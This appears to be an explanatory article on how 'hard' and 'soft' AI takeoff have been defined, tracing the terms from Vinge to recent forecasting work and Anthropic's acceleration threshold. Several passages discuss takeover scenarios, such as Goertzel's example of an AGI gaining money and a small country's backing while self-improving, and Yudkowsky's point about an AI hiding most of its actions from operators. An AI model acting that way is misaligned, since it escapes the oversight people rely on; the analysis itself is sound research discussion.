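# Hard and soft AI takeoff: what the terms mean and why the number of competing AGI projects matters

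## What is an AI takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that is roughly as capable as people to AI that is far more capable. No one has yet observed a complete takeoff, so people use the term when they argue about how one would go. A hard takeoff happens too quickly for the rest of the world to respond, while a soft takeoff is slow enough for rival developers, governments and the public to respond as it happens. Writers have also used "hard" and "soft" in other ways, so some disagreements about takeoff are about what the words mean.

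### The two ends of the passage

An AI takeoff starts at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* contrasts AGI with "narrow" AI, which is skilled only at certain specific tasks. A program that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else is narrow.

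A takeoff ends with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive field. Some sources put the endpoint further off. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long study from Google DeepMind, puts it at a system more capable than large organizations of people. The wiki on LessWrong, a discussion site that has hosted much of the takeoff debate, adds the condition that the AI must be able "to control the fate of civilization". A more distant endpoint makes the takeoff longer even if the AI improves at the same rate.

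Neither the start nor the end of a takeoff is clearly defined. An AI system can surpass specialists at mathematics and still fail at an office assistant's everyday tasks, so AGI may not arrive on a particular date.

### Recursive self-improvement

Most people who expect a quick takeoff do so because of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the effect of this loop to that of reinvesting the interest on a bond. If a $100 bond pays 10 percent a year, an owner who puts the interest in a drawer has $400 after thirty years, while one who uses it to buy more bonds has about $1,745.

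In symbols, let $y$ be the capability of the AI, $t$ the time and $m$ a constant. If a research effort of fixed strength works on the AI, capability grows along a straight line, $y = mt$. If the AI is itself the research effort, its rate of improvement depends on how good it already is:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my$$

The solution is exponential growth, $y = e^{mt}$ (starting from $y = 1$). Growth can in principle be faster still. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage gain per year rises as the quantity rises, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. No physical system reaches infinity. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions normally slow such growth long before that date and bend the curve into an S, but that nobody knows where those frictions would begin for AI research.

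The equation also doesn't give the speed of growth without a value for $m$. If $m$ is small, exponential growth can take decades to become substantial.

The loop can include people, and it doesn't have to be a single program rewriting its own code. An AI system is already part of such a loop if it helps engineers run experiments, or writes and sorts the training material for its successor. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the loop through training data is running now.

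### What goes into AI progress

AI developers improve their systems by adding to four things: computing power, algorithms, data and researchers.

Computing power, or "compute", is the number of calculations a developer can afford, both to train a model and to run it afterwards. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the number of calculations a dollar buys has increased about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and that spending on AI hardware has increased about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Together, these two trends have let the compute used in the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year.

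Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns and works. A better algorithm reaches the same result with fewer calculations. One measure of progress is how much compute a developer now needs to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By that kind of measure, efficiency has improved about threefold a year, and one recent estimate for modern models is nearer sixfold. Most of the gain has come from many small changes rather than rare breakthroughs. A rival would find it harder to copy or rediscover a thousand small improvements than one brilliant idea, but a single project is also less likely to find them all alone.

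*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The three growth rates above multiply to 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold a year. They call this estimate conservative but warn that the uncertainties in the three factors also multiply. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. But ability need not grow in proportion. If each step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth produces one step a year, so progress is steady rather than explosive.

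The same figures help estimate how long a new ability stays in the hands of whoever gets it first. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, even if spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload to about a quarter each year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would need about $250,000 of compute in six years. But a takeoff could be over well before then.

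Data are the text, images and records of completed tasks that models learn from. Developers may run short of high-quality human writing. Genewein and colleagues expect that models could get around the shortage fairly smoothly by learning from their own attempts at tasks, in simulation and in the real world.

Researchers decide which experiments to run and find better algorithms. Their labour is the input that makes recursive self-improvement possible. A company can add human researchers only as fast as it can find, hire and train them. If AI could do their work, the company could add research labour by running more copies, and each improvement to the AI would improve the whole workforce at once. Chips and power stations would still take time to build. One of the main disagreements in the takeoff debate is how much more progress the extra labour would produce while compute grew at its usual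 pace.

### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He considered a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

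Good's argument does not establish how fast a takeoff would be. Even if the first machine can design a better one, the second improvement might be smaller or take longer to find, because design problems might get harder faster than the designers get smarter. Good also began with a machine already smarter than every human, while most people today count a takeoff as starting at human level. His argument therefore leaves out the early part of a takeoff, when human researchers are still doing much of the work.

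Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave a reason to expect rapid change, based on an analogy with evolution. He wrote about the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 and set it out at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such mental trials at far higher speeds would bring a change as large as the one from animals to people. He called the event "the Singularity", after the points at which a mathematical or physical model breaks down, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The analogy makes a large acceleration imaginable, but it doesn't show whether that would take months or decades. Vinge himself wavered over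 what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. The essay describes the process as "runaway" and never uses the word "takeoff".

### Who first said "hard takeoff"?

The term's origin is uncertain. Its earliest traceable uses date from around the start of September 1998, in a discussion that the economist Robin Hanson organised. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of the singularity, and thirteen did (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge then replied to them. His replies were due by 1 September, according to Hanson's notice to the Extropians, a futurist email list (*Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*).

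Vinge used both terms in those answers, the earliest use of them that can still be found, and he was already worried about competing projects. He hoped for a soft takeoff, which he thought would be far safer, and feared a hard takeoff during an arms race. He described two states with military programs to build a superhuman intellect. Each was convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently, each spied on the other with steadily improving tools, and both took very large risks in the final hours.

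Vinge didn't present the terms as his own, and his only explanation was to write "soft takeoff" in brackets after "a slow transition". He may have assumed that his readers already knew the terms, in which case somebody had used them earlier, perhaps in conversation or at a conference. But the usage can't have been universal, because in May 1998 members of the same list drew nearly the same distinction between a "spike", which would be close to instantaneous, and a "swell", which would be rapid by historical standards but not instant. The writer Damien Broderick, whose book had introduced "the Spike", objected that he had meant only a horizon past which nobody can see, however fast the change came (Broderick (1998), in *Spike or Swell*).

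Later that September, Vinge (1998) described three possible futures in *Singularity*: no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely, followed by no Singularity. The terms then covered every route to superhuman intelligence, including biology and linking people to computers. Later, they were mostly used for AI alone.

Later explicit definitions differed. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, defined a hard takeoff as self-sustaining, without giving a duration, whereas Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, said it would take perhaps under 100 hours.

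Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which ran for weeks in late 2008, did the most to settle the vocabulary. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. The term "hard takeoff" was already at least ten years old, but the debate gave it the nickname "foom", which imitates the sound of something suddenly expanding. The debate also separated local from global takeoff, a distinction the older terms had blurred. Hanson had listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the others, including the number of competitors and how much information leaks between them. Yudkowsky replied that the post should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff". In a local takeoff one project outgrows all the others, and in a global takeoff many advance together. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which to expect.

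### Takeoff and timelines

People often confuse takeoff with AI timelines. AI Impacts defines a timeline as an expectation about how long it will be before important AI events, especially the arrival of human-level AI. Takeoff is about how the transition goes once it has started, rather than when it starts.

A short or long timeline can come with a slow or fast takeoff. Someone might expect AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2045, which is a short timeline with a slow takeoff. Someone else might expect AGI in 2070 and superintelligence a week later, which is a long timeline with a fast takeoff. The second scenario leaves more time to prepare before AGI arrives, but almost none between AGI and superintelligence.

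The two subjects are still connected, in a way that confuses people. If AI substantially speeds up research well before it reaches human level, progress accelerates earlier and more smoothly, with no sudden jump at AGI. Many writers would call that a "slow" takeoff, even though the early speedup also makes AGI arrive sooner. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post on this problem, warns that policymakers who hear "slow" will confuse a smooth takeoff with a distant one. It suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead, with "soft" and "hard" as acceptable alternatives.

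### The projects of late 2026

In this debate, a *project* is one organisation, or one tightly joined group, building AGI under a single leadership. Several projects are running at once. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and are some months behind the leaders. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. As an example, Genewein and colleagues mention the translation of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. In *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, written for *TIME*, Booth (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies racing to automate AI research. Genewein and colleagues judge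 that this automation "has only just begun".

Two questions remain. The first is what separates a hard takeoff from a soft one, since people have used the terms to describe a takeoff's length, its suddenness and its effect on the balance between projects. The second is whether the number of competing projects matters if AI comes to improve itself rapidly. Rivals might hold the frontrunner back or push it to go faster.

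## What do "hard" and "soft" takeoff mean?

Writers classify takeoffs by economic growth and by how much work AI can do, as well as by length, suddenness and effect on the balance between projects. The same takeoff can be hard by one of these measures and soft by another. Many writers say "fast" and "slow" instead of "hard" and "soft". Matthew Barnett, who studies AI forecasting, collected about a dozen definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* because people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something he hadn't expected.

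### How long it takes

The simplest definitions are based on how long the takeoff lasts. On LessWrong's wiki, a hard takeoff lasts minutes, days or months, and a soft one lasts years or decades. Vinge set a much stricter limit for a hard takeoff in 2005, about 100 hours. A takeoff could be soft because the AI's learning method needs more hardware than anyone has, or because the AI has to learn from real-world events that it can't speed up. If each experiment takes a year and the AI needs its result to design the next, ten experiments take at least ten years.

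The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three classes of takeoff in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the policy research organisation RAND, gives their durations as minutes to days for fast, months to years for moderate, and decades to centuries for slow. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and developers time to test their systems as they became more powerful.

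The two scales differ in the middle, where many forecasts fall. Bostrom classifies both a six-month and a three-year takeoff as moderate, while LessWrong classifies the first as hard and the second as soft. Bostrom also uses a later endpoint than most people would. His is AI vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined, which is a higher bar than AI that beats the best person in each field.

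In *Semihard Takeoff* (2014), AGI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a category between hard and soft takeoff. He defined a hard takeoff as going from below human level to superhuman in five minutes or a similarly short time. He thought this unlikely, because people watching the system would probably notice it ordering hardware or using the network in strange ways. In a semi-hard takeoff, an AGI takes a few years to get from slightly below human level to far above it, with help from people and institutions. In Goertzel's example, an AGI makes a fortune on the financial markets, buys the support of a small country's leaders and keeps improving itself there, while other countries see no good reason to attack. He added that even taking five years to get from toddler level to human level, and five more to superhuman, would be a "foom" on the timescale of human history.

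Each of these measures of takeoff needs a starting point, and Tobias Baumann doubts that "human level" can provide one. He argues in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* that, because AI's abilities are so uneven, a system that matches people at its worst task will already be far better than them at most others. "Human-level AI" would then mark the end of the transition to powerful AI rather than its beginning, and Bostrom's measure would start after most of the change had happened.

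### Whether one project pulls away

Yudkowsky's hard takeoff is partly about speed, but mainly about one AI system overtaking the world. In Barnett's summary, a single intelligence quickly becomes so competent that the rest of the world can't control it. Yudkowsky's 2001 definition, by contrast, included no condition about rivals. Recursive self-improvement is the usual explanation of how a hard takeoff would happen, but Yudkowsky later suggested that it might not be necessary.

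Barnett suggests that a soft takeoff could be any takeoff that isn't hard in this sense. That makes "soft" a broad category. If ten rival projects all reached superintelligence in the same week and kept one another in check, the takeoff would be soft, even though no government could have intervened.

The definition also depends on how large a lead a project needs. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. Baumann notes that an AI could gain such an advantage without being superintelligent, so a project could beat its competitors before the takeoff was over.

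Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about locality. He expected that no single project or small group of projects would build a system that outstripped everyone else's. He also argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, though people often take him to have predicted slow change. He had in mind whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular human brain on a computer. Output that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold in a year, whereas it now takes about twenty years to double. Barnett lists this view as a "slow" takeoff, in quotation marks, because only the gap between the leading projects would grow slowly.

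Locality can also be a matter of degree, ranging from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself with almost no outside help. A project that writes its own algorithms but buys its chips from the same factory as its rivals is somewhere in between. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, expects AI to arrive as many separate services rather than as one system that can do everything. In his view, technology already helps improve technology, so the world as a whole is already improving itself.

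A reader commenting on Barnett's catalogue distinguished two kinds of takeoff with many participants: a *collective* takeoff, in which many systems improve without competing much in the short term, and a *multipolar* one, in which they actively compete. The reader was more worried about the second, because competition would reward rapid improvement and might push the systems to put every available resource into beating one another. Both kinds are soft under Yudkowsky's definition.

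### What happens to economic growth

In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined slow and fast takeoff using world economic output alone. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Christiano added that a slow takeoff would also include an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

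In symbols, let $W(t)$ be the rate of world output at time $t$, and let $t_1$ be the start of the first one-year period in which it doubles. The takeoff is slow if there is a time $s$ such that

$$W(s+4) \geq 2\,W(s) \quad \text{and} \quad s+4 \leq t_1$$

The second condition requires the four-year period to end before the one-year doubling begins. Without it, almost every takeoff would count as slow, because the four years that end with a one-year doubling usually include at least a doubling overall.

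Even a "slow" takeoff means faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Output grows about 9 percent a year if it doubles in eight years, and about 19 percent if it doubles in four. If annual growth goes 10, 20, 30, 50 and then 100 percent, output multiplies by about 2.6 in the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If growth instead goes 3, 3, 10, 30 and then 100 percent, output multiplies by only about 1.5 before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast.

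There may also never be a one-year doubling. Barnett calls it "no takeoff" if AI never pushes economic growth to a very high rate, perhaps above 30 percent a year. This could happen even if somebody builds superintelligence.

Tom Davidson turned Christiano's idea into a scale in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his 2023 study for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He divides each doubling time by the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow, and doesn't label the values in between. In his historical figures, the four ratios between 1100 and 1913 were all between about 2 and 3, and every later one was below 2, so the Industrial Revolution wasn't a fast takeoff by this measure. The shift to agriculture may have been, because its ratio was plausibly above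 4.

He also proposed a simpler measure, the time world growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 percent a year. Growth of 5 percent would be a sign that something unusual was happening, and at 20 percent he expected people to be struggling to keep up.

Measures based on output can mislead when a small sector grows quickly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI improves gradually but remains too small to affect total output until just before it takes over. Suppose AI produces 0.1 units of output and everything else produces 100. AI output grows fivefold every year, and the rest grows by 3 percent. After four years AI produces 62.5 units, and total output has grown by only 75 percent. In the fifth year the total more than doubles. The takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI output grew at the same rate throughout.

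A takeoff might also not show up in output at all. Kokotajlo warns in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI could take control of the world before growth accelerates. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky similarly predicted that growth would stay near 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep earlier AI from changing the economy much. His example was vaccines, which researchers could already design in a day, so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely speed up their delivery. If the AI that killed everyone then consumed the solar system within days, he was willing to count that as the first one-year doubling. On that reading, he expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, but the doubling would come after everyone was dead.

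Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows twelve economic indicators and is updated monthly, finds "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". Seven indicators are neutral, including output growth, which is near its historical average. Three give mild evidence of takeoff, and two give strong evidence: capital's share of income and the share of business assets that consists of software and research. Both are continuing upward trends that began long before today's AI, and the Lab's method deliberately counts this as evidence. Output growth matters more for Christiano's definition, but it doesn't measure how fast AI is improving inside the companies that build it.

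### How much work AI can do, and how much it does

Davidson separates a *capabilities takeoff*, which is about what AI can do, from an *impact takeoff*, which is about its effect on the world. Either one can be faster than the other. Capabilities might rise quickly while regulation and safety concerns keep AI out of most workplaces for decades. Or early AI systems might spread slowly and later ones quickly, so most of the impact arrives at once. Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction between takeoff and *diffusion*, the spread of AI through the economy. If capabilities rise quickly inside laboratories but spread slowly outside, people outside may not know until a developer releases something.

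Davidson mainly measures takeoff by AI's capabilities, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100 percent. He weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020, so a task that brought in 1 percent of all pay makes up 1 percent of the total. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there are enough chips to run enough copies to replace everyone doing the task. An AI that can write any legal contract hasn't automated contract writing if the world has only enough chips to run one copy.

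Davidson admits that the 20 percent threshold is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5 percent was too low because one success, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to reach it. At 50 percent, AI might already be transforming the world. He valued 20 percent at roughly $10 trillion a year, since world output was about $100 trillion and about half of that paid for labour.

This measure ends about where Bostrom's begins. In Davidson's simulations, the median time from 20 to 100 percent was about three years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years, and a tenth took more than 12.5. He separately guessed that getting from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. That would make the part after AGI a hard takeoff on LessWrong's scale, though the three-year median alone might suggest a soft one.

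Baumann proposes measuring takeoff by how long autonomous AI systems take to go from 10 percent of the world's economic activity to 90 percent. Ordinary software doesn't count, because it doesn't make its own decisions in the relevant sense. The measure doesn't require a date when AI becomes "human-level", and it works whether AI is one system or thousands. Comparing the time from 10 to 50 percent with the time from 50 to 90 can also show acceleration. In practice, it would be hard to separate AI's contribution from people's when they work together. If people had capable AI but chose not to use it, Baumann would count the share of economic activity it could take over.

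He also points out that calendar time may be the wrong unit if everything else has sped up too. *Economic time* measures a period by how much the economy grows during it. At today's rate, one doubling is about twenty years of economic time, so

$$\text{economic years} = 20 \times \log_2 \frac{W_{\text{end}}}{W_{\text{start}}}$$

A transition during which output quadruples takes forty economic years, or twenty per doubling, however long it takes on the calendar. In an economy like Hanson's that doubled every three months, a one-year transition would take eighty economic years. *Political time* similarly measures changes in the relative power of people, institutions and values. Baumann thinks a takeoff could well be quite fast in calendar time and much slower in economic or political time.

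### Whether progress jumps

A jump in progress is different from fast progress. Katja Grace's 2018 study for AI Impacts, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure well above what its past trend would predict. It measures the size of the jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. For example, chess program ratings jumped in 2007 by a bit more than five years' worth of progress.

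Jumps of more than about ten years of progress seem to be rare. Grace had confirmed about five across all technologies and knew of several other likely cases. She left out measures that start from zero, because by those measures even a trivial change, such as a new brand making its first scooter, counts as infinitely many years of progress.

Recursive self-improvement doesn't have to produce a discontinuity in this sense. Each improvement might come only a little faster than the one before, with no single advance far above the trend. Grace noted that if this process became fast enough, it would look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it. An AI could therefore go from human level to superintelligence in a month without a discontinuity.

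Barnett built his definition on Grace's. In a *continuous takeoff*, powerful AI develops roughly as people would have expected from extrapolating past progress. He describes two difficulties with this definition. First, a mathematically continuous curve can still be extremely steep, so some people prefer the terms "gradual" or "incremental". Second, the expected path depends on which period people extrapolate from. Someone who extended the growth of the 1700s into the 1800s would have missed the Industrial Revolution. If growth keeps shifting into faster modes, as Hanson thinks it does, a straight extrapolation will be wrong at every shift.

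Whether a takeoff looks hard or soft also depends on what people measure. Yudkowsky argues that some measure will always look continuous. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it almost could. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing is nearly as good at hiding as one that can hide everything. But the first might behave well because its operators would catch it, while the second misbehaves. A small increase in the ability to hide would then lead to a large jump in damage.

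### One history under every definition

The following history is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Projects A and B are far ahead of all others and never more than two weeks apart.

- January 2028: AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks.
- January 2029: The best systems are slightly below human level. People still do most AI research.
- January 2030: AI now does all the AI research at both projects. Both have AGI, and AI could readily automate 100 percent of cognitive tasks.
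- July 2030: Both projects have AI vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined.
- January 2031: The first emergency law on AI takes effect. Autonomous AI accounts for 10 percent of the world economy.
- January 2043: Autonomous AI accounts for 90 percent of the world economy.

World output lags because factories, robots and power stations take years to build. Until 2031 it grows at the usual rate, doubling about every twenty years. It then doubles over the eight years to January 2039, again over the next four years, again over the next two, and again in 2045 alone.

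An index of AI ability, which used to rise 10 points a year, rises 20 points in 2029 and 30 points in the first half of 2030. The projects release new versions every few weeks, and no version adds more than 3 points.

| Definition | What happens in this history | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can the world respond in time? | The first law comes six months after superintelligence | Hard |
| Vinge: under about 100 hours | Six months from AGI to superintelligence | Not hard |
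| LessWrong: months or less | Six months | Hard by length |
| Bostrom: three classes | Six months | Moderate |
| Goertzel: a few years from just below human level | Eighteen months | Closest to semi-hard |
| Yudkowsky (2001): self-sustaining | AI does all the AI research | Hard |
| Yudkowsky: one system outstrips the world | A and B stay level | Soft |
| Hanson: no small group pulls away, and output doubles within months | A and B leave everyone else behind, and output lags | Neither part fits |
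| Christiano: a four-year doubling comes first | Output doubles from 2039 to 2043, then within 2045 | Slow |
| Davidson: ratios of doubling times | 2.5, then 2, 2 and 2 | In between, then slow |
| Davidson: growth from 5 to 20 percent | Twelve years | Slow, though there is no set cut-off |
| Davidson: 20 to 100 percent of tasks | Two years | No set cut-off, but faster than his median |
| Baumann: 10 to 90 percent of the economy | Twelve calendar years, or forty economic years | Slow, though there is no set cut-off |
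| Grace: size of the largest jump | 3 points, or under four months of past progress | No large discontinuity |
| Barnett: in line with past progress | 3.5 years ahead of the old trend by July 2030 | Not continuous, if the trend is a straight line |

LessWrong's result is less clear than the table suggests, because the wiki also describes a hard takeoff as local and abrupt. Six months is short enough for a hard takeoff, but a takeoff in which two projects stay level with each other isn't local.

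Hanson's view fits this history badly for a different reason. He expected that not even a small group of projects would pull away from the rest, and here two do. The takeoff is still soft by Yudkowsky's definition, because two systems overtake the world rather than one.

Grace's and Barnett's definitions also give different results, although Barnett started from hers. From January 2029 to July 2030 the index rises 50 points, compared with 15 at the old rate. The extra 35 points equal three and a half years of ordinary progress, but they come from many small steps, so by Grace's measure there is no large jump. Someone who had expected progress to speed up as AI took over the research might even call the whole path continuous.

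The definitions can also be applied at very different times. By July 2030, anyone with access to the two projects could apply Bostrom's classes. Christiano's test could not be settled until January 2043, when the first four-year doubling was complete, more than twelve years after both projects had superintelligence.

Small changes to the history affect only some of the results. Suppose a fire destroys B's main data centre in February 2030, and A continues alone until nobody can control its system. Yudkowsky's result changes from soft to hard, and LessWrong's description now fits in locality as well as length, but the dates and growth figures can stay the same. Suppose instead that A and B stay level, but output keeps growing at 3 percent a year until 2045 and then doubles. Christiano's result changes from slow to fast, while Yudkowsky's stays soft.

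## Is the distinction worth defining precisely?

Someone who predicts a "soft" takeoff might mean that it will last for years, that no project will get far ahead of the others, or that economic growth will speed up first. A stricter definition wouldn't end this confusion, because "hard" and "soft" don't describe a single thing that people could measure. Forecasters and the people who write safety policies still need precise terms, so they have mostly turned to defining particular events, such as AI doubling the pace of AI progress.

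### Why a stricter definition might not help

The length of a takeoff is the time between the arrival of AGI and the arrival of superintelligence, and neither date is precise. Even if everyone agreed that superintelligence arrived in July 2030, they might date AGI anywhere from January 2028 to January 2030, because AI's abilities are uneven. The takeoff would then have lasted between six months and two and a half years, which could make it either hard or soft on LessWrong's scale. Setting the limit for a hard takeoff at exactly twelve months wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is in the dates.

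Experts' survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues cite a set of answers from 2023 in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, even though a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. Part of the gap may be the time it takes to put such machines to work. But different framings of the same question, with the same definition, also moved the answers by ten to fifteen years. If a survey asked experts to choose between "hard" and "soft" without defining the terms, their answers would depend on both definition and framing, and nobody could tell what the totals meant.

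The two words also have to cover duration, abruptness, locality and *warning*, which is the time between the first clear signs and the last moment when anyone could change the outcome. Even if each of these four variables had only two values, there would be sixteen kinds of takeoff. They wouldn't be equally likely, since a very short takeoff makes it easier for one project to get far ahead of the others, but people seriously expect some of the kinds that are hard on some variables and soft on others.

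### Gradual at first, then abrupt

Issa Rice's wiki note *Soft-hard takeoff* describes one such mixture. AI changes the world gradually, as in a typical soft takeoff, until some system has nearly human-level general intelligence. That system then crosses a threshold, and the rest goes like a typical hard takeoff. Rice found few discussions of the idea. One came from Drexler, who thought that any fast takeoff would probably start in a world already far into a slow one.

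Rice used the case to check the practical conclusions that Christiano had drawn from his distinction between slow and fast takeoff. Two of the benefits of a slow takeoff remain: people would see that AI was going to transform the world, and policymakers would have time to respond. But developers might spend years testing safety methods on the earlier systems and then find that the methods fail on AGI, because it works differently or is harder to control. Rivals might also have nothing nearly as good when the first project gets AGI. Rice thought this project would have a massive advantage, which Christiano had listed as a feature of fast takeoff.

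A government that expected a soft-hard takeoff would therefore have time to write laws, as in a soft one, but couldn't rely on old safety tests, as in a hard one. If it had to label the takeoff simply "soft" or "hard", it would be wrong about either the time available or the reliability of the tests.

Rice also suspected that Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about different stages. He saw no clear disagreement between them over the speed of the final stage, and he wondered whether Yudkowsky had ever been describing the period before it. Yudkowsky's comments in 2021 support the first point more than the second. He expected the economy to carry on much as usual until superintelligence arrived, whereas Christiano expected AI to transform the economy first, so they did disagree about the earlier period.

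Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano misdescribed his view by writing that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. He called this disingenuous because "sooner" means sooner relative to the date when superintelligence becomes possible, and the two sides disagree about that date. Suppose one person expects AI to start transforming the economy in 2035 and to become superintelligent in 2040, while another expects little change until superintelligence arrives in 2030. The first person expects big effects five years before superintelligence, but still expects them five years later than the second person does.

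Christiano had also described a fast takeoff as growth rising from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30 percent. Yudkowsky was on the "fast" side of the debate, but he didn't expect growth like that at any point.

### Why forecasters and policies need precise terms

Nobody can score a forecast of a "soft takeoff" if the forecaster can decide afterwards what the term meant. Forecasting a specific event by a set date solves this. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together two AI forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, for what he expected to be a debate. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on much more than he had expected. Their main disagreement was over the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20 percent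 and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent.

A common way to score such forecasts, the Brier score, is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome:

$$\text{penalty} = (p - x)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability, and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Kokotajlo's figure is taken as 60 percent, his penalty is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Erdil's penalty, at 20 percent, is 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. One result proves little, since events with a 20 percent chance happen often, but a long series of results would show whose probabilities to trust.

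Shared definitions make it easier to separate substantive disagreements from those that are only about words, but they won't make everyone agree. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training in the same organisations often reach very different conclusions, even when they use the same data and definitions.

Safety policies need precision so that people can tell when a rule applies. If a company promised to add safeguards "before a hard takeoff", outsiders couldn't say whether it had broken its promise. Sarma and colleagues recommend observable triggers, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. When one of these happens, planners should revisit any plan that assumed AGI was a long way off. Even such triggers can be ambiguous, since a "multiweek" project might be one that takes the AI weeks, or one that would take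 a person weeks and the AI an afternoon.

### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

One company has already written a trigger of this kind into its rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models, and the version that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

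- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The speedup is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The second condition excludes a company that doubles its pace just by buying chips faster. Its progress would slow again when the extra money ran out, whereas AI systems that are better at research might build even better ones.

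The threshold doesn't depend on anyone's definition of AGI or superintelligence, but it leaves out most of what people have meant by a hard takeoff. A company could meet it by doubling its pace and then stay at that pace for ten years, or every leading company could meet it in the same month. The threshold can still serve as a warning, because a company could meet it well before its AI could do all the research alone.

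In a securities filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this definition. In *AI #193*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called this a highly scary sentence to put in such a document. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

The second condition sets a numerical threshold, but whether it is met can depend on how people read the word "attributable". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs Cotra, estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. That is enough if AI only has to be the main cause, but falls slightly short if AI has to account for a full doubling by itself, because 80 percent of a doubling is a factor of $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$.

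### The AI Futures Project's milestones

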